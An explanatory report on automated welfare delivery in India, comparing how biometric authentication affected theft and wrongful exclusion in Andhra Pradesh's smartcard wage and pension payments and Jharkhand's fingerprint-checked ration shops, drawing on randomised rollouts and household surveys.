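# Automating welfare decisions: the evidence on corruption, wrongful exclusion and AI

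## What frontline officials decide, and how theft and exclusion are measured

Welfare automation means using machines to check who claimants are, hand out money or food, or decide who qualifies, all work that officials once did by hand. Dutch officials began to mechanise student grants in the mid-1960s, and automation is now very common. By 2013, at least 230 programmes in more than 80 countries were using fingerprints or similar body measurements to identify and pay people (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, *Building State Capacity*, 2016).

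Theft is a large part of the reason. The same three economists cite case studies in which as much as 70 to 85 per cent of money meant for the poor never reached them. The opposing worry is that automation will deny benefits to people entitled to them. Both happen, sometimes in a single reform, and a government that looks only at its own accounts will have trouble telling them apart.

### Discretion

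A frontline official is the person who deals directly with the claimant, such as a caseworker, ration dealer, village leader or paymaster. Discretion is that person's practical freedom to decide who gets what. Officials may have plenty of discretion even when the rules give them no choice, because nobody else is watching.

A dealer who runs a village ration shop can use discretion to steal or to help. The dealer can demand a bribe before handing over any grain, or weigh out four kilos and write down five. The dealer can also give grain to a widow they have known for thirty years when the scanner rejects her fingerprints, worn smooth by decades of field work. A device meant to stop the theft may also stop the dealer from helping the widow, and may even stop only the help.

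The standard account of this freedom is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), in which the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of teachers, police officers and welfare workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He also wrote that overloaded workers process people in bulk and at worst resort to favouritism and stereotyping, and that agencies consistently favour some clients against their own regulations. He still thought that society was not ready to leave decisions about people to machines.

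*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed decisions at the Dutch student-grant agency. Officials used to know most of their applicants. They sometimes rang students to ask how they were, and they estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department concluded that a student who arrived by car could pay for university without help. Once computers took over storing the files and printing the decisions, the agency had to turn more and more of the assessment into formal rules that the computers could apply. In a fully automated agency, system analysts and software designers are the key actors, and Bovens and Zouridis ask who checks their discretion. That matters partly because a designer's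 bad rule can harm every student it covers, while a prejudiced official could harm only the students whose cases they handled.

### What a machine can take over

*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2022) breaks a government transfer into separate tasks. A machine can do any one of them while people do the others, so readers learn very little about a reform from the word "automation" alone.

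One task is *authentication*, which means confirming that the person at the counter is the person on the record. This lets officials check that the household collecting rice today is the one surveyors classed as poor last year, and that it has not already collected at another shop. It also confirms that a live person is there, so a fingerprint check can catch *ghost beneficiaries*, names on the roll that belong to no living, present person. In some settings identity barely matters. For example, a clinic that can test someone for COVID and admit them on the spot gains little from knowing who they are.

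Another task is moving money or goods and accounting for them. A treasury can send wages to a bank account instead of through a chain of district and village offices. It can release grain to a dealer in advance, then compare the stock with the dealer's records of what was distributed.

The remaining task is deciding eligibility, such as whether a family is poor or a person is disabled. Better authentication alone does not improve these decisions. If surveyors wrongly class a rich household as poor, scanning its members' fingerprints every month only confirms that the benefit is going to the household on the list. Identity numbers do help with matching lists, for example by comparing the poverty roll with the government payroll to find civil servants wrongly listed as poor.

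The way a government checks identity should depend on the kind of theft it faces. Linking each benefit record to an identity number (*seeding*) and repeating this every few years may be enough to deal with ghosts. Requiring a fingerprint at every purchase burdens recipients much more, and Muralidharan and colleagues think the case for it is clearest where the government wants people to be able to collect from any shop.

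### Aadhaar

Much of the best evidence comes from India, which uses Aadhaar to check identity. *About Your Aadhaar*, published by UIDAI, the authority that runs the system, describes a random twelve-digit number linked to a person's ten fingerprints, two iris scans and facial photograph. Any resident, including children, can enrol. The number is proof of identity but confers no right of citizenship. It also carries no information about income, so it cannot by itself establish that someone qualifies for a benefit.

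India began issuing Aadhaar numbers in 2010. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) reports about 1.34 billion live holders and over 3,100 benefit schemes using the system. Holders can confirm their identity by fingerprint, iris, face or a one-time password. The ministry says checks can fail because of bad connections, mismatched fingerprints or personal details, invalid passwords or faulty devices. It also notes that, under the Aadhaar Act of 2016, officials may not refuse an eligible person for lacking a number or failing a check, and must accept some other proof. Dealers in remote villages may not follow this rule.

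Enrolment in Aadhaar is formally voluntary, but in 2018 India's Supreme Court let the government require it for welfare benefits, except for children. The requirement is still spreading. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reported that buyers of subsidised cooking gas would need a biometric check for refills from 1 October. A few weeks later, a minister complained that Aadhaar was too easy to obtain and proposed using voter cards alongside it for welfare. No formal order had followed by mid-November, according to *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (Governance Now, 2026). There is some evidence for the minister's complaint. In 2015 Delhi had Aadhaar numbers equal to 128 per cent of its adult population, which the issuing authority attributed to old census figures and migration. The authority has also been slow to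 retire the numbers of people who have died.

### Leakage, errors and two kinds of fraud

*Leakage* is the value a government pays out minus the value that intended recipients receive. *Building State Capacity* gives an example from India's rural job scheme. A labourer earns Rs 100. The official who keeps the attendance sheet reports Rs 150 and hands over Rs 90. The state pays Rs 150 and the labourer receives Rs 90, so leakage is Rs 60, or 40 per cent of what the state paid.

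The Rs 60 has two parts. Ten rupees come out of the labourer's own wage. This is *quantity fraud*, giving a real recipient less than the entitlement and keeping the rest, and the labourer can notice it. The other Rs 50 comes from the taxpayer, through billing for work that nobody did, and the labourer may never hear of it. In its extreme form, this overbilling becomes *identity fraud*, collecting benefits in the name of a nonexistent person (a "ghost") or of a real person who does not collect them. Muralidharan and colleagues call these real people "quasi-ghosts": officials bill the state for their labour, but they get neither work nor pay.

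A fingerprint reader is effective against identity fraud because the registered person has to be present, but it does little to stop quantity fraud. A ration dealer can still scan a customer's finger, record the full ration and hand over four-fifths of it. In theory customers could refuse to scan until they have the whole amount, but Muralidharan and colleagues leave open whether people with only one ration shop and no savings ever manage this.

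Mistakes about who gets the benefit are also of two kinds. An *inclusion error* is a benefit paid to, or in the name of, someone not entitled to it. An *exclusion error* occurs when an entitled person gets nothing or less than is due. These categories overlap with fraud. Quantity fraud produces both leakage and an exclusion error. A benefit paid in a ghost's name is both an inclusion error and leakage. A benefit paid to a well-off family that got onto the poverty list through a careless survey is an inclusion error, but researchers who compare official payments with what listed households receive will not count it as leakage.

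Some harm falls outside all these definitions. A person who needs three trips to get the full ration loses time and wages but is not counted as an exclusion error. Muralidharan and colleagues report that in Rajasthan fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed the biometric check at the first attempt, though about 96 per cent passed within four. Of those who left the ration shop with nothing because the check failed, 70 per cent had to come back the next day.

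### Why savings prove little

Governments often announce how much an identity reform has saved. Suppose a district has 100 ration cards of equal value, and a dealer collects on three that belong to ghost beneficiaries. The government orders everyone to link their card to an identity number and cancels the cards that nobody links. The cancellations remove the three ghost cards, but also the cards of five real households, one because the holder is bedridden and four because a clerk mistyped their numbers.

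Spending falls by 8 per cent. Only 3 points of that was fraud, and the other 5 are food that entitled families no longer get. The government's accounts would show the same fall if all eight cards had been ghosts, or if all eight had been real.

Measuring leakage alone also does not show whether entitled households have been excluded. Before the reform, the government paid for 100 rations and real households received 97, so leakage was 3 per cent. Afterwards, it pays for 92 and real households receive all 92. Leakage has fallen to zero, but five of the 97 entitled households now receive nothing. A study therefore has to measure leakage and exclusion separately.

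Measuring a reform by its savings can also miss its benefits. If a dealer skims a tenth of every ration and a reform stops it, recipients get more food but government spending does not change.

Real savings figures have the same problem. Muralidharan and colleagues cite an official claim that India saved $2.1 billion in food subsidies by removing 23 million duplicates, and object that without data on the households nobody can know how many of the 23 million were genuine. The Indian news site The Wire reported on a sample survey of ration cards that the state of Jharkhand had cancelled as ghosts between 2016 and 2018, which found that close to 88 per cent of the sampled cards had belonged to genuine households.

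This kind of check compares official payment records with independent evidence of what people received, usually a household survey. Researchers draw names from the official list and try to find each person in the village. Some of the people listed do not exist, some have never heard of the payment, and others received only part of it. A sample drawn from the current list misses anyone the government has removed or never enrolled, so a study of exclusion also needs the old lists or a fresh sample of the population.

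### When the same people fail every month

Two systems with the same exclusion rate can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a monthly pension depends on a check that fails for 5 per cent of pensioners each time. If the failures are independent from month to month, the chance of receiving every payment in a year is 0.95¹², or 0.54, so about 46 per cent of people miss at least one. The chance of missing all twelve is 0.05¹², or about two in ten quadrillion.

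Now suppose the failures come from worn fingerprints, and the same 5 per cent fail every time. They get nothing all year and everybody else is fine. For 1,000 pensioners the two cases look like this:

| Payments missed in the year | Independent failures | Same people every month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 people | 950 people |
| One | 341 | 0 |
| Two | 99 | 0 |
| Three to eleven | 20 | 0 |
| All twelve | 0 | 50 |
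| Payments missed in total | 600 | 600 |

The average loss is identical, at 0.6 payments per person. Most families can get through one missed pension payment by borrowing or eating worse for a month, but hardly anyone poor enough to qualify can get through twelve. The right-hand column shows *systematic exclusion*, in which the same people are excluded every time because one rule or system fails them everywhere.

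A survey about last month finds 5 per cent of people excluded in both cases. A survey of missed payments over the whole year finds 46 per cent affected in the mild case and 5 per cent in the terrible one, so the mild case looks nine times worse. Researchers can tell the two apart only by following the same people over several months.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. Dropped connections and dead batteries affect people almost at random, but worn fingerprints affect some groups more than others. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* names widows, the elderly and manual workers among the groups that fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops hit hardest. Human officials don't treat people at random either, since a dealer who despises a family's caste can short-change that family every month. But the family may find a fairer dealer in the next village, while a pensioner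 whose fingerprints don't match the national database will fail the check at every shop that uses it.

### Finding out what a reform did

Exclusion was common before scanners were introduced, so the number of people excluded does not show how many the scanners excluded. India's 2019 *State of Aadhaar* survey, as summarised by Muralidharan and colleagues, attributed an exclusion rate of 1.5 per cent in subsidised rations to Aadhaar-related errors and 3.2 per cent to other errors. For pensions, the figures were 0.5 and 5.7 per cent. To measure a reform's effect, researchers need a comparison group to estimate how many people would have gone without benefits if the reform had never happened. Comparing the same place before and after is not enough, because harvests, budgets and local officials also change.

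In a *randomised rollout*, chance decides which areas get a reform first, and the areas still waiting serve as the comparison. This is practical when a government cannot convert every subdistrict at once and has to pick some order anyway. With enough subdistricts, the early and late groups should be alike on average in everything except the reform, so a later gap between them is its effect. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran such experiments in two Indian states with similar fingerprint technology. Recipients gained in Andhra Pradesh, but in Jharkhand legitimate beneficiaries bore substantial costs, as they report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025).

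A *natural experiment* is a comparison made possible by events or rules that the researchers do not control. For example, a ministry might introduce a new payment system district by district and later scrap it. If sales fall as each district joins and recover when the system ends, the system is the likely cause. Because the districts did not join in random order, the researcher has to argue that sales in the early districts were not already on a different trend.

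Reforms rarely reach everyone they are meant to reach. An *intent-to-treat estimate* is the effect of being assigned the reform, however fully officials carried it out. Suppose half the payments in the chosen areas switch to the new system within two years, and theft across those areas ends up 10 points lower than in the comparison areas. The intent-to-treat estimate is 10 points, even though the effect on the payments that did switch may be nearer 20. Comparing people who got the new card with people who did not would be misleading, because ghosts cannot enrol and bedridden people often don't, so the two groups differ from the start. Comparing whole areas, as the lottery assigned them, avoids this bias. It also shows what happens after a minister orders the reform, including the effects of delays and local sabotage.

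## Andhra Pradesh: biometric cards for wages and pensions

Andhra Pradesh, a state in south-eastern India that then had about 85 million people, introduced fingerprint cards in two programmes for the rural poor. The National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme (NREGS) promises every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. The government relies on the work, mostly small irrigation jobs and improving poor farmland, to deter people who don't need the money. Social Security Pensions go to poor people who are over 65, widowed or disabled, or who worked in certain traditional trades that have declined. Most pensioners got Rs 200 a month, about $3.

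### How officials paid people before the cards

A household that wanted work got a jobcard, which listed its members and had blank spaces for their days of work and their pay. An official called a Field Assistant ran the worksite and recorded each worker's attendance and output on a paper sheet. Staff at the subdistrict office typed up the sheet and sent the record to the state, which released the wages. The money passed through the district and subdistrict to the worker's post office savings account. To get the cash, the worker travelled to a branch post office and showed the jobcard and a passbook.

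Many workers, especially those who couldn't read, never made that trip. They gave their passbooks to the Field Assistant, who withdrew the cash in bulk at the post office and handed it out in the village. The Field Assistant also reported how much work each person had done, and controlling both the reports and the wage accounts made overbilling easy. Skimming from wages that workers knew they had earned was riskier and seems to have been rare, since only about 2 per cent of workers said they had paid a bribe to collect their money.

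Even the wages that reached workers came late. The law gave the state 14 days to pay, but Muralidharan and colleagues found that workers waited 34 days on average and then spent nearly two hours travelling and queuing to collect their money. The law also promised work, but only 3.5 per cent of households said that people in their village could get it whenever they wanted.

Pensions were simpler to pay. In the first week of each month, a village officer paid a fixed sum to a fixed list of people, who signed or thumbprinted a paper roster. About 6 per cent of pension money went missing, compared with roughly 31 per cent of NREGS wages.

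### The Smartcard system

The state changed how recipients proved who they were and, at the same time, who handed them the cash.

Enrolment teams took each person's photograph and fingerprints, usually all ten, and opened a bank account in that person's name. Most people received a Smartcard with a chip that held these details. To collect money, they put the card into a small machine, which prompted them to scan one randomly chosen finger and compared the scan with the record on the card. If they matched, the person got their cash and a printed receipt, and some machines also read out the transaction in Telugu, the local language. Because the fingerprint record was on the card, the machine didn't need to consult a central database, which most Aadhaar checks require.

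The cash now came through banks. The state assigned each district to one bank. The bank hired a technology firm, which hired someone in each village to pay people. The rules called for this person to be a woman who lived in the village, had finished secondary school and was not related to any village official, though the firms couldn't always find one. Banks and firms shared a 2 per cent commission on every payment in the villages they had converted to the new system. The Field Assistant still reported the work but no longer had any reason to handle the money.

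A village could switch to the new system once 40 per cent of its recipients in a programme had enrolled. The new paymaster then paid everyone in that programme, including people without a card. She paid them in cash and ticked them off on a paper roster. So from the day a village joined, the system had a manual override, a permitted way to pay someone when the automated check fails.

### The lottery

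The project began in 2006, but by late 2009 the banks responsible for 8 of the state's 23 districts had made almost no progress. The government gave those districts, which had a rural population of about 19 million, to banks that had succeeded elsewhere and agreed to let a lottery decide which subdistricts would go first. Muralidharan and colleagues assigned 112 subdistricts to the first wave and 45 to the last, and put 139 in between so that the state could keep working while they did their surveys. They compared the first wave with the last, which was more than two years behind.

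In the summer and autumn of 2012, surveyors visited households drawn from the official lists in 880 villages and got answers from 8,114 of them. They asked what each household had earned from NREGS in seven weeks of May, June and July, and the researchers compared the answers with the state's payment records. The surveyors also made unannounced visits to worksites and counted the people there.

By then only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts went to people with cards. Coverage ranged from 31 per cent in one district to nearly 100 per cent in another. Some local officials, who stood to lose income, tried to influence who got the paymaster jobs or cited problems with the cards as a reason for delay. Reaching half in two years is not slow for this kind of change. The United States took over 15 years to move all its Social Security payments to electronic transfer. The results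 below are intent-to-treat estimates, so they reflect the effects of a half-finished reform.

| | Late subdistricts | Difference in early subdistricts |
|---|---|---|
| NREGS earnings per household, per week | Rs 146 | +Rs 35 (24 per cent) |
| Official NREGS payments per jobcard, per week | Rs 127 | no significant change |
| NREGS leakage | 30.7 per cent | −12.7 points |
| Pension leakage | about 6 per cent | −2.8 points |
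| Time to collect a wage payment | 112 minutes | −22 minutes |
| Wait between work and pay | 34 days | −5.8 to −10 days |
| Households that did NREGS work in the study weeks | 42 per cent | +7.1 points |

### How solid the theft figures are

Households earned more while the government spent no more, so the extra money must have come from what officials had been keeping. The share of the budget that officials kept is harder to estimate, because many households hold several jobcards and the survey sampled only one of them. As a result, households in the late subdistricts reported earning Rs 146 a week when the state had apparently paid them only Rs 127, which would mean that leakage was negative. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated from a national survey that households with jobcards had an average of 1.9, and scaled up the official payments to match. This gave leakage of 30.7 per cent in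 the late subdistricts and 18 per cent in the early ones.

The scaling also magnifies the noise in the data. If the cards had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. Muralidharan and colleagues put the fall at 10.8 points in their 2014 working paper and 12.7 in the published version. Without scaling, the gap between official payments and reported earnings fell by about Rs 25 a week, with a margin of error from roughly zero to Rs 50. It is fairly safe to say that theft fell, especially as earnings rose by a clearer margin and the pension figures, which need no scaling, moved the same way, but the often-quoted 41 per cent cut in NREGS leakage is much less certain.

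Workers might also have lied to the surveyors because officials in the early subdistricts had coached them. Muralidharan and colleagues tested for this with a questioning method that shows how many people in a group have been asked to lie without identifying any of them, and found no significant difference between the groups. They also counted 39 per cent more people at worksites in the early subdistricts during the unannounced visits. That count is too noisy to be conclusive alone, but it is consistent with a 24 per cent rise in earnings.

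### Quasi-ghosts

The cards did very little to reduce the number of true ghosts. About 11 per cent of the NREGS households that the surveyors looked for did not exist or had moved away for good, and the share was much the same in both groups of subdistricts. This is unsurprising, because the state never stopped paying people without cards and never purged its lists.

The number of quasi-ghosts fell. These are real villagers in whose names officials bill for work that was never given. In the late subdistricts, 26 per cent of the jobcards with a recorded state payment belonged to real people who reported receiving nothing. The share was 8.4 percentage points lower in the early subdistricts. Nearly all the extra earnings went to households like these, while those already getting some pay got about as much as before.

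Without a biometric card, a Field Assistant can hold the passbook of a farmer who has never been offered work on the scheme, report six days a week in his name and keep the wages. Once the farmer enrols for a card, the wages go to an account that opens only with his fingerprint. If the Field Assistant keeps reporting the six days, the farmer is paid for work he hasn't done. If the Field Assistant stops reporting them, money in the scheme's budget goes unspent. The remaining option is to give the farmer six days of work. The share of households working on the scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points while official payments stayed flat, which suggests that many officials did this.

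Officials did not invent more ghosts to make up what they had lost. They told Muralidharan and colleagues that the state capped NREGS spending, which would have left little room for extra claims. Payment records fit this, since total payments in the two groups moved together almost week by week. Officials also kept running the scheme. Field Assistants handled no other programme from which they could take money, and with 18 per cent of wages still leaking, NREGS was probably still worth their effort. These explanations are inferred from payment records, surveys and some conversations, not from direct observation of Field Assistants' decisions.

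### Time, cost and wages outside the scheme

Pay came sooner and more predictably, which matters to families who can't borrow cheaply while they wait. The time pensioners spent collecting their money barely changed, because the old system had already paid them in the village.

The cards cost about $4 million a year to run in the eight districts for NREGS and $2.3 million for pensions. Muralidharan and colleagues valued the 22 minutes saved on each wage payment at Rs 7.3, using the farm wage in June, when it is fairly low. Over a year this came to $4.5 million, a little more than the NREGS cards cost. They estimated that theft fell by $38.5 million a year for NREGS, a figure that depends on the uncertain 12.7-point estimate, and by $3.2 million for pensions. *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*, from J-PAL, the research network that backed the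 trial, describes these sums as savings of more than $40 million. The treasury saved none of this, because the money moved from officials to workers and pensioners.

Among the recipients surveyed, 90 per cent of NREGS workers and 93 per cent of pensioners preferred the cards to the old system. However, 60 per cent of the workers feared that the biometric reader would fail when they went to collect their wages, and 63 per cent feared that they would lose the card and get nothing. The surveyors asked only people who had used a card or enrolled for one, so the figures leave out anyone who had tried to enrol and failed.

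The reform may have had its largest effect on people's other jobs. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) used the same lottery and found that the reform had raised beneficiary households' earnings by 14 per cent and cut poverty by 26 per cent. Only 14 per cent of the income gain came from NREGS itself. The rest came mainly from private employers, who had to pay more once labourers could count on an alternative. Muralidharan and colleagues think this happened because landowners had been able to hold wages down, and note that employment grew more in villages where fewer people owned the land.

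### Fingerprints or new paymasters?

The fingerprints and the new paymasters arrived together, so the lottery measures only their combined effect. To get a rough idea of their separate effects, Muralidharan and colleagues used the incomplete rollout. In the early subdistricts, some villages had not switched yet, and in the villages that had, many households still had no card. The table compares each of these groups with the late subdistricts.

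| | Village switched, household has a card | Village switched, no card | Village not yet switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collect wages | −33 minutes | −33 minutes | +5 minutes |
| NREGS leakage, per week | −Rs 71 | +Rs 3 | −Rs 12 |
| Pension leakage, per month | −Rs 12 | +Rs 7 | −Rs 12 |

In villages that had switched, people without cards saved as much time as people with them. The new organisation, especially having a paymaster who lived nearby, therefore seems to have made payment faster. Theft from NREGS fell only for households with cards, which suggests that the fingerprints reduced it. Workers' post office accounts had given them little protection for years because the Field Assistant could operate them, so a new bank account alone would probably not have been enough.

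These comparisons are not experimental, since no lottery decided who got a card. Muralidharan and colleagues also counted every ghost household as having no card, so leakage among cardholders would look lower even if the scanners prevented no theft. Pension theft fell by the same Rs 12 in villages that hadn't switched yet, where fingerprints can't have been the cause. Village officers may have become more careful because they knew the cards were coming, or the figure may be noise. The claim about faster payment is safer, since everyone in a switched village used the same paymaster, with or without a card.

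### Why exclusion did not rise

Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that, on average, biometric payment cut off people who couldn't enrol or whose fingerprints wouldn't scan, although critics had expected it to. More households got NREGS work, and the number of people on pensions did not change. The lists from which the researchers drew their sample had neither shrunk nor changed in make-up, so the reform hadn't removed people from them before the survey.

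Muralidharan and colleagues also ranked households from worst to best on earnings, delay and collection time, and found that at every rank the early subdistricts did at least as well as the late ones. This is reassuring but doesn't show that nobody lost. If the cards had cut off one widow and given work to one farmer who used to get nothing, the rankings would look the same. The results by card status are also somewhat worrying. In villages that had switched, households without a card were 12 percentage points less likely to have done NREGS work than households in the late subdistricts. The researchers attribute this to active workers being keener to enrol, which is plausible, but the data would look much the same if Field Assistants had passed over people without cards.

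The way the state ran the system makes widespread exclusion unlikely. It never made the card compulsory. People without one could collect payment against the paper roster, and cardholders whose fingerprints the machine rejected could still be paid. In a 2022 review of a decade of such reforms, Muralidharan and colleagues described the overrides as liberal and credited simple ones, such as taking a thumbprint on paper, with keeping people from losing their money. Officials in the state's Krishna district were still using overrides in 2018 and 2019.

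Generous overrides protect bedridden pensioners, but they also allow payments to ghosts to continue. The state's willingness to pay people without cards probably explains why there were still ghosts in 2012. Muralidharan and colleagues at first regarded this as a loophole, but came to think that the state had been wise to tolerate some improper payments to avoid excluding people who were entitled to the money.

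The slow pace helped too. The state spent three to five years on the rollout and had worked through most of the practical problems in other districts before the lottery began. The government chose both the overrides and the slow pace because it wanted recipients to get better service and was content to leave spending where it was. Jharkhand, under pressure to save money, made fingerprint checks in its ration shops compulsory within months. Muralidharan and colleagues, who evaluated both programmes, consider this difference in aims the main reason the two states' results diverged. Their judgment is reasonable, but the Andhra Pradesh lottery never varied the overrides or the pace, so its results don't show how much either contributed.

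### How far the result travels

The eight districts resembled the rest of the rural state, and the government itself ran the programme at full scale, so the results don't depend on whether officials could take over and expand a small pilot. The researchers wrote in VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* that other states might struggle to follow because Andhra Pradesh "inarguably leads many of its peer states in administrative capacity". But a state with worse theft and longer delays has more to gain.

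The kind of theft probably matters more than the quality of the administration. Officials stole from NREGS mainly through identity fraud, and a programme that suffers mostly from quantity fraud would gain far less from fingerprints. The spending cap also mattered. In states such as Bihar, which left large amounts of NREGS money unspent, an official who lost one source of income might have had room to claim more elsewhere. The survey also provides little evidence about the long run. The average village in it had been on the new system for 14.5 months, which covers two busy seasons but is perhaps too short for officials to find a way around it.

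State leaders nearly scrapped the cards in 2013. Local officials could not openly complain about losing their cut of the payments, so they told their superiors about broken machines and inconvenienced villagers, and state leaders had no easy way to check these reports. The survey results, including the 90 per cent approval, helped to persuade the leaders to keep the cards.

According to J-PAL, India's Finance Ministry later cited the study in its economic surveys for 2014–15 and 2015–16 to argue for biometric checks in all anti-poverty schemes. The experiment had covered two schemes that paid cash, and neither required people to pass the check to get their money.

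## Jharkhand: fingerprint checks at ration shops

In 2016 Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began requiring fingerprint checks for food from the Public Distribution System (PDS). The PDS is India's largest welfare programme and costs about 1 per cent of the country's GDP. Under the National Food Security Act of 2013, the government must cover 75 per cent of the rural population and 50 per cent of the urban population. At the time of the reform, most people on a household's ration card could each buy 5 kilos of grain a month, at Rs 3 a kilo for rice and Rs 2 for wheat, which was 80 to 90 per cent below market prices.

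### What a dealer can gain

The grain reaches households through more than 527,000 ration shops, each run by a dealer who sells it to cardholders. A family of five pays Rs 75 for its 25 kilos of rice. If the subsidy is 85 per cent, the same rice would fetch Rs 500 on the open market, so a dealer who sells it to a trader instead makes an extra Rs 425. In 2011–12 about 42 per cent of the programme's grain nationally did not reach the intended households, according to an estimate that Muralidharan and colleagues cite.

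A dealer can take that rice by claiming it for ghost beneficiaries, telling a real family that the stock hasn't arrived, or giving the family less than its due. Giving short rations is common in Jharkhand, where it is called *katauti*. In The Wire, the researcher Abinash Dash Choudhary called it the most common irregularity in the system and argued that Aadhaar does little or nothing to stop it.

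Before the reform, dealers kept paper records, and the state sent each shop enough grain for every card on its list, regardless of how much the shop had sold the month before.

### A purchase under the new rule

Under the new rule, a household could buy grain only if at least one member had an Aadhaar number and its ration card was linked to that number. The household had to complete both steps before the fingerprint check.

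At the shop, the dealer looked up the household on an electronic point-of-sale machine, and a member whose Aadhaar number was on the household's record put a finger on the scanner. The machine sent the scan to the Aadhaar database, which reported whether the fingerprint matched. If it did, the dealer could hand over the grain. The machine kept a digital record of the sale, and the fingerprint match served as the customer's signature.

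Nazar Khalid, a researcher at the non-profit r.i.c.e., argued that the system works only if the machine, the remote servers, the fingerprint reader and the internet connection all work at the same time. If each worked on 95 per cent of visits, independently of the others, the purchase would go through on 81 per cent of visits (0.95⁴).

If the fingerprint check failed, the customer could scan again, try another finger, come back another day, or send a relative whose Aadhaar number was also on the ration card. A widow living alone had no such relative to send. A one-time password worked only for people with a phone number on their Aadhaar record. Jharkhand had no effective manual override, so customers went home without food if none of these options worked.

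### The experiment

The state let Muralidharan and colleagues randomise the order in which it introduced the checks across 132 subdistricts in ten districts. It started with 87 and added the other 45 about nine months later. The sample represents 15.1 million people in 17 of the state's 24 districts. Surveyors interviewed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries once before the reform and three times afterwards, and the researchers compared their answers with official records of the grain sent to every shop. At the first follow-up, in early 2017, the 45 later subdistricts were still using paper.

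Jharkhand moved much faster than Andhra Pradesh. Within six months, 95 per cent of households in the early subdistricts had at least one member's number on their card. In those subdistricts, 91 per cent of households said that their shop was using the check, compared with 6 per cent in the later subdistricts. The intent-to-treat estimates are therefore close to the effect of the checks.

| | Later subdistricts | Difference in early subdistricts |
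|---|---|---|
| Leakage, as a share of the value the state sent out | 20 per cent | no meaningful change |
| Beneficiaries who got nothing in a given month | 15 per cent | +2.4 points |
| The same, among households with unseeded cards before the reform | about 20 per cent | +10 points |
| Monthly rice and wheat received by those unseeded households | about Rs 460 | −Rs 49 |
| Cost of collecting the ration | Rs 41 | +Rs 7 (17 per cent) |

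Government spending did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Muralidharan and colleagues also found no meaningful change in grain quality, market prices or how well beneficiaries ate. Customers made about twice as many wasted trips to the shop, which explains part of the higher collection cost.

### Why theft did not fall

At most 3 per cent of the cards belonged to ghosts. Most of the people who got nothing in a given month were real beneficiaries who told the surveyors they hadn't been able to collect their rations. A fingerprint check removes ghosts, so even a perfect check had few to remove here.

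In Andhra Pradesh the cards had also protected quasi-ghosts, because a cardholder's cash normally stayed with the paymaster until the fingerprint matched. In Jharkhand the dealer already had the grain. If a family never came or failed the check, its rice stayed in the shop, and the state sent another full delivery the next month. The new machines recorded the unsold rice, but at first the state did not act on these records. Dealers could also still scan a customer's finger and then hand over too little grain.

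Defenders of the reform can reply that authentication was only a first step, because the state planned to use the digital records to cut deliveries to dealers, as it did from July 2017. Dealers seem to have expected this. Those in the early subdistricts expected the going bribe for a shop licence to be 72 per cent lower, which suggests that they expected a licence to be worth much less. They also reported 18 per cent lower profits, but this is hard to reconcile with unchanged leakage, and dealers have a reason to understate their profits to surveyors, so the expected bribe is probably better evidence.

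### Who lost their food

The average rise of 2.4 points is not very certain. If the checks had no effect, chance could produce a difference this large up to one time in ten, and researchers usually require stronger evidence than that. Muralidharan and colleagues extrapolate from this rise to estimate that nearly 300,000 people lost access to their rations, so that estimate is equally uncertain.

The losses were concentrated among the 23 per cent of households that had not seeded their cards before the reform. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points, a 50 per cent increase. Averaged over all households, that is 2.3 points, which is nearly the whole average effect. These households were poorer and less educated than other cardholders, and more often from disadvantaged tribes.

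This comparison is more reliable than the comparisons by card status in Andhra Pradesh. The researchers knew who had an unseeded card before the lottery took effect, so they could compare unseeded households in the early subdistricts with similar households in the later ones.

Muralidharan and colleagues found that the effects were no worse where the mobile signal was weak, although many critics had expected the worst results there. This makes sense if the main obstacle was a missing Aadhaar number, because a family with no member's number on its ration card fails the check even where the connection is excellent.

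The published version of the study concludes that the harm came mainly from how the state managed the transition. Losses were concentrated among unseeded households, which supports this conclusion because an override could have let them buy grain while they sorted out their paperwork. India's Supreme Court required such overrides in September 2018, about two years after the first machines arrived. But the experiment didn't test an override, so nobody knows how many of the 300,000 it would have protected. An override for unseeded cards also wouldn't have made much difference to seeded households whose members had to make a second trip.

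### The survey that came to the same answer

The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, with Nazar Khalid, Anmol Somanchi and student volunteers, surveyed Jharkhand households in June 2017 and concluded that compulsory fingerprint checks had brought "pain without gain". In a later article for Ideas for India, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi wrote that the checks had done little to reduce leakage, partly because false identities had not been a serious problem before. They also wrote that the checks had excluded people and caused a great deal of inconvenience, and questioned whether the technology suited ration shops in rural Jharkhand at all.

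The Wire reported early survey findings that 10 to 15 per cent of the population was having difficulty. This figure isn't comparable with the experiment's 2.4 points because it includes many people who were already missing out under the old system. In the subdistricts that still used paper, 15 per cent of beneficiaries got nothing in a given month.

The survey team's interviews are more useful for showing where people got stuck. The Quint retold several of these stories. One villager could not walk to the Aadhaar enrolment booth, another had no identity document to enrol with, and a third lost her pension because of a typing error on her Aadhaar card. All three ran into problems before the fingerprint scan, so a better scanner would not have helped them.

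Drèze's team and Muralidharan's agree about the fingerprint checks, though they later disagreed publicly about what happened when the state started cutting deliveries. Muralidharan and colleagues wrote that their study confirmed the earlier "pain without gain" result, and Drèze told The Wire that the experiment's findings on exclusion and cancelled cards matched what his surveys had found. Their agreement is strong evidence because one team used a lottery and the other a household survey, and neither was inclined to defer to the other.

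### Why most deleted cards belonged to real families

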